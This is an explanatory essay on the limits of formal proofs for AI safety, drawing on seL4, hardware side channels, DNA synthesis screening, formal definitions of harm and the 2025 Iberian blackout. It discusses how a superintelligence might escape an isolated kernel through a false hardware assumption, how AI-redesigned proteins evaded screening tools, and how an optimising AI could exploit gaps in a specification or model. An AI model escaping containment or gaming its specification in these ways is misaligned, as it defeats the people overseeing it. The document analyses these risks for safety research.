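A verified compiler failed in much the same way. CompCert comes with a proof that its machine code does what the C program does. In 2011, John Regehr's group tested it and other compilers with random programs. Fisher and colleagues report that the group found 325 bugs across all the compilers. The bugs in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. The group found no case of wrong code in the proved part after about six years of processor time.

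In the mailing-list exchange, Jones (2017) questioned how much credit the proofs deserve. Fonseca and colleagues had compared the verified systems with unverified ones, but Jones wanted a comparison with systems whose makers had spent the same resources on finding bugs some other way. That is a fair demand, and the seL4 figures don't provide such a comparison either, since nobody spent 20 person-years testing the kernel. For superintelligence, where the bugs are matters more than how many there are, because an attacker who knows which part has a proof will attack somewhere else.

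### Leaks through time and flips in memory

Hardware can undermine a proof's guarantees even when every line of code is correct. The 2009 seL4 proof models C memory as a function from addresses to bytes, so writing to one address changes nothing at any other. Real memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in tightly packed cells, and reading one row rapidly and repeatedly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. Researchers published this effect, now known as Rowhammer, in 2014. The kernel allows a program to read its own memory, but on a vulnerable chip those reads may change data belonging to another program or to the kernel, even though the theorem remains true of its model.

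Timing can also leak a secret. Suppose the camera program fills the processor's cache with its own data before the encryption component runs. Afterwards, the camera program times how long each piece of its data takes to read. The slow pieces are those the encryption component pushed out of the cache, so they show which parts of the cache it used. If that depends on the secret key, the camera program learns something about the key. Klein and colleagues argued that the keys on the quadcopter could not leak because no other component had access to them, but a timing attack doesn't need access to the keys. In 2018 the Spectre and Meltdown attacks showed that processors leave similar traces when they guess which instructions will be needed and run them early.

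The seL4 information-flow proof explicitly excludes leaks through timing. The team's early result about time did not address these leaks. It set an upper limit on how long each kernel operation can take, which matters to a flight computer that has to respond within a deadline. The developers have since designed countermeasures in which the kernel divides the shared caches between compartments, clears the processor's other traces at every switch, and makes each switch take the same length of time. In 2023 members of the team published a formal model of these measures that connects them to the earlier information-flow proofs. The model requires hardware that lets the kernel clear or divide everything that could carry a trace, and existing processors often don't allow this. A proof about the model also doesn't yet show that a finished kernel on a particular chip prevents the leaks.

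### Hardware proved against physics

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the researchers behind the guaranteed-safe framework, propose extending the proof to the hardware. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) describes "provably compliant hardware", devices that run only software with a proof that it meets stated requirements. Designers would use a model of physics to prove that the devices themselves are safe. Sensors would detect any attempt to open or alter a device, which would then erase the secret keys it needs to work. The paper's central argument is that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible.

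This would deal with some of the failures above. A model that included the leakage of charge between memory cells would expose Rowhammer, and a designer could then space the cells or refresh them to prevent it. But a proof covers a design, and each manufactured chip has its own small defects. Somebody would have to measure how far a chip can depart from the design and prove the result for every chip within those limits. The physics in the proof would also be simplified, since nobody can calculate the behaviour of a whole processor atom by atom. Somebody would have to decide which effects to leave out, and the memory model that left out Rowhammer must have seemed reasonable in 2009.

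Parts of this proposal existed long before 2023. Banks keep their keys in security modules, some of which erase the keys when somebody tampers with the case, though the evidence that these modules work comes from testing and inspection. Researchers have also proved that processor designs follow their instruction sets, but these proofs cover only a chip's logic, not its electrical behaviour. In 2009 Klein and colleagues described the Verisoft project, which was working on a complete stack of proofs from the processor up to the applications, although its simplified kernel ran about a hundred times slower than it could have.

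In 2026 the rest still seems to be a plan. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government what AI security most needs. A tamper-proof module to protect an AI's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, ranked eighth in importance. Formal verification of security properties, such as that an AI cannot copy itself out of the system it runs on, ranked ninth. The paper describes both as things to design. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from such recommendations, but that probably didn't lead them to overlook a finished product.

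### An adversary that searches the assumptions

The isolation theorem for seL4 holds however capable the program is, even if it is superhuman, because the model already covers everything the program's permissions allow it to do. This property is rare in computer security, and it is the record's best argument for formal verification.

The evidence for the assumptions is weaker, because it depends on who has looked for flaws in them. The red team's skilled members had the source code and could not find a way out in six weeks. That is little evidence about an adversary that searches faster, knows more about processors and has no deadline. Such an adversary could ignore the proved code and would need to find only one false assumption about the start-up code, the assembly, the cache handling, the chips, the installed permissions or the programs in the other compartments. If there were 20 assumptions,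 each independently 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them held would be about 82 percent. To reach the 99.9999 percent that RedState attributed to the Bloomington ordinance, the average chance of being wrong about each assumption would have to be about one in 20 million. Nobody can claim that for a processor when the attacks of 2014 and 2018 took most of the industry by surprise.

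People can improve these odds by running the AI on simple, slow chips with no shared caches, keeping it away from any hardware they have not inspected, and changing the design as soon as somebody finds a new effect. The explicit list of assumptions helps with all of this because it shows where to look. A government could reasonably require such a kernel under any powerful AI it allowed. The kernel would provide good evidence that the AI cannot escape through a kernel bug, but much weaker evidence that it cannot escape at all.

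Even perfect isolation would leave the permitted channel open, as with boxing. On the helicopter, a geofence limited the effect of false camera data by restricting where the aircraft could fly, regardless of what the camera reported. Nobody knows what would similarly limit the effect of most messages people would want from a superintelligence.

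## A DNA synthesiser that must refuse dangerous orders

A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA from a typed sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for DNA's four chemical units. Laboratories use the strands to develop vaccines, enzymes and diagnostic tests, and often buy them from specialist companies. The same machine could make part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin, so companies use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences.

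Making a DNA synthesiser refuse dangerous orders looks like an easier job for formal proof than most, because the output is a string of letters, whereas a message from a superintelligence could be about anything. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy tasks that need no complex specification. A far more ambitious worked example in the paper would reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen, a toxic chemical or anything else that damages health, and accept sequences likely to do good. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is similarly ambitious and describes how proofs could stop a bioterrorist at every stage. An AI would produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesisers would not run without a proof of safety.

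### The list claim and the harm claim

Advocates make two different claims about the synthesiser. One is that it never makes a sequence on a given list, and the other is that it never makes anything harmful.

With L for the list, the list claim is:

for every sequence s that the machine makes, no part of s is in L.

An engineer can prove this the same way she proved that the tank never overflows. For each letter in the order, the control program compares the stretch starting there with every entry on the list, and it refuses the order at the first match. The invariant is that no stretch starting at a letter already checked is on the list. It holds at the start, when the program has checked nothing, and each step preserves it because a match ends the run. The machine starts work only after the program has checked every letter, when the invariant covers the whole order.

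The trusted base includes the assumptions that the control box runs this program, that the machine joins the letters it receives, and that nobody has edited the list. The tamper-proof hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would help ensure all three. If the assumptions hold, the guarantee, like seL4's isolation theorem, covers even a superintelligent customer.

The harm claim is much harder to prove. A verifier would need a world model that predicts which protein a sequence produces, what the protein does in the body, and what people will do with it. The last prediction is necessary because a laboratory may order a fragment of a virus to make a vaccine, while somebody else orders the same fragment to make a weapon. A machine that receives only the sequence cannot distinguish these two orders, however much biology its designers know.

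### AI-redesigned proteins

*Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, October 2025) showed how far the two claims can diverge. The researchers used open-source AI software to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, then checked whether the screening tools that DNA companies use would flag the redesigned versions. Thousands were not flagged. Proteins with different sequences can do the same job, and Eric Horvitz, a co-author, writes on his page about the study, *The Paraphrase Project*, that screening methods are "not necessarily designed to detect engineered sequences".

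The team worked with four DNA companies on patches, which are now in use. According to Wittmann and colleagues, the patches greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to keep the original protein's function. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that the patched tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. All the sequences were computer predictions, so it is unclear how many would have worked as real proteins.

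If the old software had come with a proof of the list claim, the proof would have stayed correct throughout the study, because the redesigned sequences were not on the list. The patches changed the specification, so the companies would have needed a new proof. The 97 percent success rate applies only to the designs in one trial, and a much more capable design system might produce very different ones. One scientist raised a harder problem in a comment published by the Science Media Centre, which gathers expert reactions for journalists. Companies already screen for known proteins of concern, but someone would have to predict which new proteins will become a concern.

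### "A thousand years of progress in microbiology"

Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticises the harm claim in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He reads Tegmark and Omohundro as asking DNA machines to formally verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he says would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". RNA is a close chemical relative of DNA, and by his account scientists don't know what 40 percent of the RNA in humans is. They recently found that some of it forms rectangles in the gut, and they have little idea what it does there. The proof would also need quantum chemistry calculations far beyond what anyone can do now.

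The thousand years is a figure of speech, and AI may well speed up biology. But his objection to the harm claim seems right for any machine that people could build soon. It doesn't apply to the list claim, which needs no biology once the list exists.

A middle claim is that the machine makes no sequence that a particular computer model predicts has a dangerous function. A verifier could prove this, since it concerns only the machine and the model. But the model would probably be least reliable for proteins unlike any that scientists have studied. On the framework's scale of specifications, the list claim is about halfway up, as a hand-written rule for a limited property, and the harm claim is near the top.

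To check the harm claim, a verifier needs a mathematical definition of "harm", which even a perfect model of biology would not provide.

### Harm as a loss against a default

The philosopher Ben Bradley has called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and suggested replacing it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for something better, and point to recent attempts at a formal definition. Most of these start from the idea that an action harms a person if she would have been better off otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula:

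harm = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here a is the action someone took and y is the outcome. The formula compares y with each outcome y\* that the person affected might have had under a default action, such as giving no treatment. U is how good an outcome is for that person, and P is the probability that y\* would have happened, given what did happen. The "max" counts only losses, so a benefit in one case cannot cancel a harm in another.

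Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent of patients survive, so a specification that scores only survival rates cannot distinguish the treatments. Doctors, however, prefer treatment 1. If the default is no treatment, and survival is scored as 1 and death as 0, the formula also favours treatment 1. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients, since half of the 20 percent it kills would have survived without it.

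The 10 percent figure, however, depends on the assumption that the patients whom treatment 2 kills would otherwise have survived as often as anyone else. No trial can check this directly, because the same patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. Judging by death rates alone, which are the same for both treatments, the harm from either could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. Telling them apart requires knowing how they work. Without that knowledge, a cautious verifier would assume 20 percent for both.

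The formula can be useful where good data and a plausible mechanism exist. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of how the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole relieves symptoms, fitted to clinical trials. Compared with the dose that relieved symptoms most on average, a lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent.

They also proved that better scoring of outcomes cannot prevent this sort of harm. Under mild conditions, for any rule that scores only what happens, and not what would have happened otherwise, some change in the environment makes following the rule needlessly harmful, even if the system retrains in the new environment. A specification for harm therefore needs a world model that represents what would have happened otherwise, as well as predicting what will happen.

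### The choice of default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it leaves her below that level and if it, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. (Halpern also co-wrote the framework paper.) In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the three give the amount as

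max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where u is how well off the person is, d is the default and u′ is how well off she would have been under the alternative. If there are several alternatives, the largest result counts.

Take their example of a patient who can have medication or surgery. The medication keeps her stable, which is worth 0.5 on a scale from death at 0 to full health at 1. The surgery cures her completely but carries a small risk of death, say 2 percent. If the default is full health, the medication does harm whenever surgery would have cured her, which gives an expected harm of 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. The surgery has an expected harm of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the less harmful choice is surgery. But if she has taken the medication for years and is used to her condition, 0.5 is a reasonable default. Then the medication does no harm at all, the surgery still scores 0.01, and the less harmful choice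 is medication. (Beckers and colleagues use simpler sums that compare each outcome with the default alone, and they reach the same choices.)

The odds are the same in both cases, and only the default differs. A default can also depend on custom. Beckers and colleagues say that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where he can count on one, but not in European countries where nobody expects it. They consider this flexibility a strength, since people who disagree about harm can find out that they disagree about the default. That would help two governments understand their dispute over a certificate, but a verifier could not determine which default they should adopt.

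The simple formula also has a problem when someone else would have caused the same harm. Suppose a DNA company fills a dangerous order that a rival would have filled if the company had refused. The customer gets the strand either way, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Beckers and colleagues can repair this by holding fixed that the rival did not make the strand. Richens and colleagues can repair it by leaving out the effect that passes through the rival's decision.

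Someone still has to choose when to make such repairs. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals one dollar from Bob and so prevents another thief from stealing two, and a rescuer who shoots Bob to spare him from death by torture. The same equations describe both cases, yet most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and many would say that the rescuer did not. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is more than one kind of harm, and that anyone who asks whether an act was harmful must say which kind they mean. A specification would have to define the relevant kind in advance for every situation an AI might face.

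### When doing nothing is the default

Guaranteed-safe specifications often use inaction as the default. In the British programme's plan, Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This could mean the risk with the AI minus the risk without it. Treatment 2 would then score 20 − 50 = −30 percentage points and pass any limit. It could also mean the chance of harming someone who would otherwise have been fine. Treatment 2 would then score 10 percent and fail a limit of 1 percent.

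Doing nothing is a fairly good default for the DNA synthesiser, since an idle synthesiser makes nothing dangerous. But refusing every order then counts as harmless, even if one of the orders was for an urgently needed vaccine. Beckers and colleagues similarly object that, under this default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Under their own definition, with a cure as the default, leaving everyone in the earlier example untreated harms 46 percent of patients, which is the 50 percent who die minus the 4 percent whom neither treatment would have saved.

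Measuring harm against what would happen if the system did nothing becomes dangerous once people depend on it. Suppose an AI controls the ventilators of ten patients, all of whom would die if it stopped. If it carelessly lets three of them die, it has harmed nobody relative to doing nothing. The more people rely on a system, the worse the outcome if it does nothing, and the more harm a specification of this kind permits. An AI that ran a country's food supply could do a great deal of damage without leaving anyone worse off than they would be in the famine that would follow if it stopped.

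One could instead compare the present with a world in which nobody had switched the AI on. After a few years, though, the verifier would need a model of a history that never happened, and nobody could check that model against measurements.

A high default has the opposite problem. If the default is good health and a superintelligence could cure most diseases, every disease it leaves uncured counts as a harm it has done, and the specification would push it to intervene everywhere. People disagree deeply about how much a powerful benefactor owes others, and whoever sets the default would settle that question for everyone.

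### Goodhart's law

If a government chooses a definition anyway and its specification is very good, how much a small gap in the specification matters depends on how hard the system searches. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this to specifications, arguing that a proxy for harm may track real harm closely in ordinary situations but stop tracking it when a system optimises against the proxy.

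Suppose an AI has to find the cheapest way to run a factory, and the specification limits ten named pollutants in the river. Of all the processes that pass, one in 10,000 is really harmful because it releases some other poison. Suppose also that these harmful processes are cheaper than all the safe ones, since it costs less to replace a named pollutant with an unnamed one than to clean up. If the AI compares n passing processes at random, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

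1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

With the same specification, this is about 0.1 percent for a weak AI that compares ten processes and about 99.995 percent for a strong one that compares 100,000. The strong AI will pick the harmful process because it is cheapest.

The result depends on the assumption that harmful processes tend to be cheaper. If cost had nothing to do with harm, the chance of picking a harmful process would stay at one in 10,000 however many the AI compared. But rules against harm matter most where harm is profitable, and people already behave like the AI in the example. When bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, fell out of favour because of its effects on hormones, many manufacturers replaced it with the closely related bisphenol S. Later research found that bisphenol S affects hormones in similar ways.

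As a partial defence, Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising against it. In the factory, though, the goal of low cost still puts pressure on the specification. A designer could make the AI choose a passing process at random, which would bring the risk back to one in 10,000 but lose most of the advantage of a powerful search.

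In the synthesiser's case, the customers search for gaps in the specification. Their design tools can improve while the machine's list of prohibited sequences stays the same, so those gaps can matter more each year.

### Four ways to narrow the gap

Dalrymple and colleagues propose several remedies. One is to make the specification conservative, so that it forbids everything dangerous along with much that is harmless. For DNA, this could mean replacing the list of forbidden sequences with a list A of approved ones:

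for every sequence s that the machine makes, s is in A.

The synthesiser then automatically refuses redesigned proteins, because no expert has approved them. Approved sequences can still be misused, and the experts can still make mistakes. The drawback is that every new vaccine has to wait for a review.

A conservative rule about something physical can still work when the system is superhuman. Such a rule might limit the sequences a machine makes, the computers an AI may run on or the equipment it may operate, and it needs no definition of harm. Approved lists work badly for a general system's ideas, because people would want a superintelligence mainly for plans that nobody has thought of. A list would exclude those plans until experts had judged them, and the experts would understand them less well than the AI does.

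Another remedy is to use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. Suppose experts give 95 percent weight to a specification under which a plan does no harm, and 5 percent to one under which it certainly does. The plan's expected risk is 0.05, which exceeds a limit of 0.001. Even a small doubt can therefore block a plan, and a system that searches for loopholes has to find one that works under every specification with significant weight.

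This also helps with disputed defaults. In the medical example, a limit of 0.05 under both defaults rules out the medication and allows the surgery. A limit of 0.005 rules out both, so somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable for the patient to get neither. With a superhuman system, this remedy helps against harms that people have thought of and disagree about, but it gives no weight to a harm that appears in none of the specifications.

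It can also be easier to write a specification for the whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define mathematically what it means for a self-driving car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian, but "the car never hits a pedestrian" is fairly easy to state. For DNA, the whole system includes customers, laboratories and the makers of the machines, since a laboratory with its own synthesiser doesn't need to order from a company. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, a co-author of the 2025 study, points to a 2023 US executive order that encourages equipment-makers to screen their customers, with the aim of creating several layers of control. He probably means President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so that layer may be weak.

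Layers like these would still help against a capable adversary, as long as it cannot defeat them all in the same way. But the system-level approach works best as a source of specifications when the bad outcome is a physical event that people can recognise, such as a collision or a flood. For a general superintelligence, the whole system is society, and the specification would again have to define harm.

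AI could also help people find the holes in specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise candidate specifications and to generate cases in which two of them disagree. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of writing specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the proving, the things people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that reveal edge cases and hidden assumptions. This approach worked in the 2025 study, where AI software produced the counterexamples, and people recognised the problem and patched the tools.

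That sequence depends on people being able to recognise a counterexample. A biologist can usually see why a redesigned version of a known toxin is worrying, but she may not see what is wrong with a plan involving twenty steps of unfamiliar chemistry and economics. Even a long search that finds no counterexamples is only a test, limited by the critic's ability. A critic as capable as the superintelligence might find what weaker ones miss, but people would need some reason to trust that critic.

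## A power grid run under a mathematical model

A power grid avoids most of the DNA synthesiser's difficulties with defining harm, because a national blackout is clearly bad and engineers have understood the physics of electricity for more than a century. The model gap remains. Grid balancing, which means keeping the electricity generated equal to the electricity used, was also a leading example in a British programme set up to build guaranteed-safe AI.

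### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework paper's lead author. His 2024 thesis for the programme describes an AI that helps experts write a mathematical model of a system such as a power grid, trains a controller for it, and proves a limit on the probability of failure. A gatekeeper would allow only controllers with such a proof to be used. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field where such a controller beat existing practice on both performance and robustness.

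He also had the political aim of creating a scientific consensus that the approach was feasible, which resembles the condition in the Statement on Superintelligence. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rival powers could rationally agree to limit superhuman AI to uses covered by such guarantees if they expected the restricted period to last less than 15 years and to yield more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI.

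The programme has since changed course, cancelling an £18 million award for a dedicated machine-learning team in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary progress to supply many of the capabilities the team would have developed, and said he would probably have rejected every applicant.

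Nora Ammann then took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, she moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof and made cybersecurity the first application. She also wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had "become less likely", so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

According to its programme page, ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as the grid in this reorganisation, though existing projects will run to completion. It has also announced £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

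SAGEflex, one of the surviving projects, aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries across Great Britain. The University of Oxford (2025) announced it in April 2025. Researchers already have AI methods for this, but according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, grid companies have not adopted them because they lack safety guarantees. The first objective in the research group's own description, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, is a set of test problems. ARIA reports no grid results on its programme page.

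### What a grid model contains

Dalrymple liked the grid because it fit his 2024 criteria for a first demonstration. He wanted a field that scientists already understand and can measure, where small differences in starting conditions don't overwhelm the predictions, and where the problem is hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts".

In the simplest model of a grid, the only moving part is the frequency. European electricity alternates 50 times a second, in step with large spinning generators. When people use more power than the generators receive from their turbines, the generators slow down and the frequency f falls:

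df/dt = 50 × (G − D) / 2H

G is generation and D is demand, both as a share of the capacity of the running generators. H is the inertia, the number of seconds the spinning machines could supply full power from their kinetic energy alone.

If H is 5 and a power station with 2 percent of the capacity fails, the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz per second. If a battery controller replaces any loss of this size within two seconds, a verifier can prove that the frequency, starting at 50 hertz, never drops below 49.8. This lower bound is an invariant like the one for the water tank.

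The proof can't establish anything about voltage, because voltage does not appear in the equation. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and power lines without delivering any net energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Some generators absorb it, and so do shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators can connect to the grid. Engineers who plan the balance of supply and demand often assume every voltage stays at its normal value, because this makes the equations much faster to solve.

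A fuller model includes voltages, lines, transformers and the controls of each power station. To predict a cascade of failures, it also needs the settings of the protective devices that disconnect equipment when the voltage is too high or too low, including those in the inverters that connect household solar panels. These details change all the time. Dalrymple listed keeping network models up to date with new rooftop panels as a possible project in itself.

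### The blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a 49-person panel to investigate, chaired by experts from two operators the blackout had not affected. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls this the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage.

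That morning, power and voltage had been oscillating. French and Spanish operators calmed the oscillations by following an agreed protocol, but this also reduced the load on the transmission lines, which raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 a generator's transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts. The lost generation had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. At 12:33:16 the grid lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second later 928 megawatts across several provinces. Each loss raised the voltage, which caused more generators to disconnect.

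By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the full blackout at 12:33:29, which is 32 seconds after the Granada failure.

The automatic defences worked as designed. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, to bring demand down to supply. But the panel found that they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further.

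Some early commentary blamed a lack of inertia, the H in the equation above. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values". The blackout could therefore still have happened if an engineer had proved that the frequency was safe and strengthened the proof by adding inertia.

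### What the operators had checked beforehand

Grid operators already do something close to verification. Under the N−1 rule, the grid must survive the loss of any single element, such as a line or a generator. A computer removes each listed element from the model in turn and checks that everything else stays within its limits. This covers every case on the list, as a proof would. According to Digital Substation, the grid was secure in every such calculation that the operators shared that morning.

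The accuracy of the results depended on the inputs. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish operator's own account, describes how it calculates each day the minimum number of conventional power stations it needs to control the voltage, using expected demand, trade with other countries and the plants available. In its announcement of that account, Red Eléctrica (2025) adds that it always assumes every generator meets its legal obligations.

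ENTSO-E's panel found several ways in which the real grid differed from this picture:

- Some conventional generators did not absorb reactive power as the rules required. The rules themselves demanded it only 75 percent of the time and did not specify how fast a plant had to respond.
- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, so did their absorption.
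- Many protective devices had settings that differed from the requirements or from what the grid needed.
- Small generators, such as household solar panels, also disconnected.
- Only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff switched the reactors by hand, and there was no time to connect the rest.

People still dispute who was to blame. Power Technology reports that Spain's government blamed a miscalculation by the operator, while the operator's parent company, Redeia, said it had planned enough voltage control but conventional plants had failed to provide it. According to Strategic Energy, one of the ten plants due to help became unavailable the day before, and the operator did not replace it. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, notes that the number of such plants was the lowest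 of 2025. The electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for that review, so it may favor them, while the panel included a representative of Red Eléctrica. On either side's account, the calculation failed, because the operator had scheduled too few plants or because those plants did not behave as it had assumed.

A formal verifier given the same inputs would have approved the same plan. If the model had described the devices correctly, a computer could probably have found the danger without any new mathematics.

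Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, drew the opposite lesson from the same event. Writing five weeks after the blackout, before investigators knew the cause, he argued that grids need AI controllers with mathematical guarantees. One of his sample specifications was that the voltage must never drop below a certain level, but in Spain it went too high. Adding an upper limit would fix the specification. His argument that AI could respond in milliseconds fits the evidence better, since a fast controller might have connected the idle reactors in time, though ordinary automatic switches might have done so too.

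Dalrymple said the guarantee holds only while the real setting matches the model, and he wants operators to monitor the match continuously. Spain's operators had some warning, because the voltage had been varying unusually since about 10:30, but deciding which signs matter is harder. An extract from the panel's full report, reposted as *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), shows that the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for only 16 seconds. On Europe's incident classification scale, a voltage deviation counts as a violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier swings did not meet any of the scale's criteria either. Engineers wrote the scale to report incidents, not to raise alarms, but alarm thresholds are also based on past failures, and this failure was the first of its kind.

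A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. A self-driving car can pull over, but a grid that stops is a blackout.

### The chance that the model holds

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formula for what a proof is worth when the model may be wrong. Suppose that at each step the chance of the world doing something that the model rules out is at most ε. If a verifier has proved that a policy is safe in the model, then the policy stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

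(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The proof covers every history in which the model allows each step. The first step is allowed with probability at least 1 − ε, and each later step is allowed with at least that probability, given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying these n bounds gives the formula.

If ε is one in a million, the result after a million steps is about 0.37. A controller that makes one decision a second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. If ε is one in a billion, the result after a year at that rate, about 31.5 million steps, is about 0.97.

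These figures are minimums, since a model can be wrong without anything bad happening. The water tank's forgotten gutter pipe, for example, does no damage while the tank is half empty. The true chance of staying safe may therefore be much higher than 0.37, but the proof is no evidence that it is.

In his essay on blackouts, Dalrymple mentions that nuclear plants often have to show a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. If the grid controller had to meet that standard through this formula while making one decision a second, ε could be no more than about three in a trillion. With one decision every five minutes, ε could be as high as about one in a billion, but each prediction would have to hold for 300 times as long.

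### Where ε could come from

The most direct way to estimate ε is to replay old records and count how often the grid did something the model had ruled out. As with the water tank's test runs, N steps without a miss show with 95 percent confidence that ε is below about 3/N, if the steps are independent and typical of the future. Showing that ε is below one in a billion takes three billion one-second steps, or about 95 years of records without a miss. Showing that it is below three in a trillion would take about 30,000 years.

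The steps are not independent, either. If the model has the wrong setting for a protective device, the error is present at every step but has no effect until the voltage reaches the range where the setting determines whether the device acts. The model could match the records perfectly for years, and the 95 years of records might contain only a few hours that test the setting.

Engineers can also get ε from the tolerances manufacturers promise or from expert judgement. It could come from a learned model that weighs many theories, which is Bengio's approach. But manufacturers' figures hold only for the conditions they considered, and experts have mostly seen the grid in normal operation.

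Like the 0.0004 ceiling in the ten-action example, ε has to hold in every state the policy reaches, so an average from past records may be far too low.

Suppose a model is perfect except in a band of high voltage, where it is wrong one second in every hundred. Human operators avoid the band and spend only one second in ten million there. Records then show an average ε of one in a billion, which gives a minimum chance of 0.97 of getting through a year. An AI then takes over with orders to cut costs. It finds that the grid is cheapest with few conventional plants running, and that this is still safe according to the model. Running the grid this way puts it in the band for one second in a thousand, so the average ε becomes one in 100,000. The minimum chance of getting through a day is then about 0.42, and for a year it is practically zero.

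The AI need not be malicious to find a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong. As with the factory's unnamed poisons, a stronger planner is more likely to find such a plan because it compares more of them. A rule that keeps the grid within conditions that past records cover well would bring ε back to the measured figure, but it would also rule out some of the savings that made the AI attractive. That may be worthwhile for a grid, but the rule can't be applied to plans that nobody has tried, because no records cover them.

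### Dickson's critique and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson makes the most thorough attack on this part of the framework in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. His basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the world is not a system of symbols. He gives the example of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool on the lander's software, but it covered only faults inside the program, and nobody proved anything about the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so a perfect proof of the program would leave the other 80 percent or so in place.

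Dickson argues that the AI threats people fear most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely. Even with the right equations, a model needs accurate data about the starting conditions, which is hard to collect. For example, Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but he expects it to transform modelling only when it is already superintelligent, which would be too late. He concludes that engineers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

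Steve Omohundro answered that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has well-tested models. He added that engineers can design new systems to be provably safe, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He is mainly concerned with infrastructure (software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on), and he admits that replacing today's systems may involve great hardship. Another commenter doubted the argument from physics. He said that engineers rarely derive anything from fundamental laws, and instead use rough local models and build in large margins to suppress effects they can't predict.

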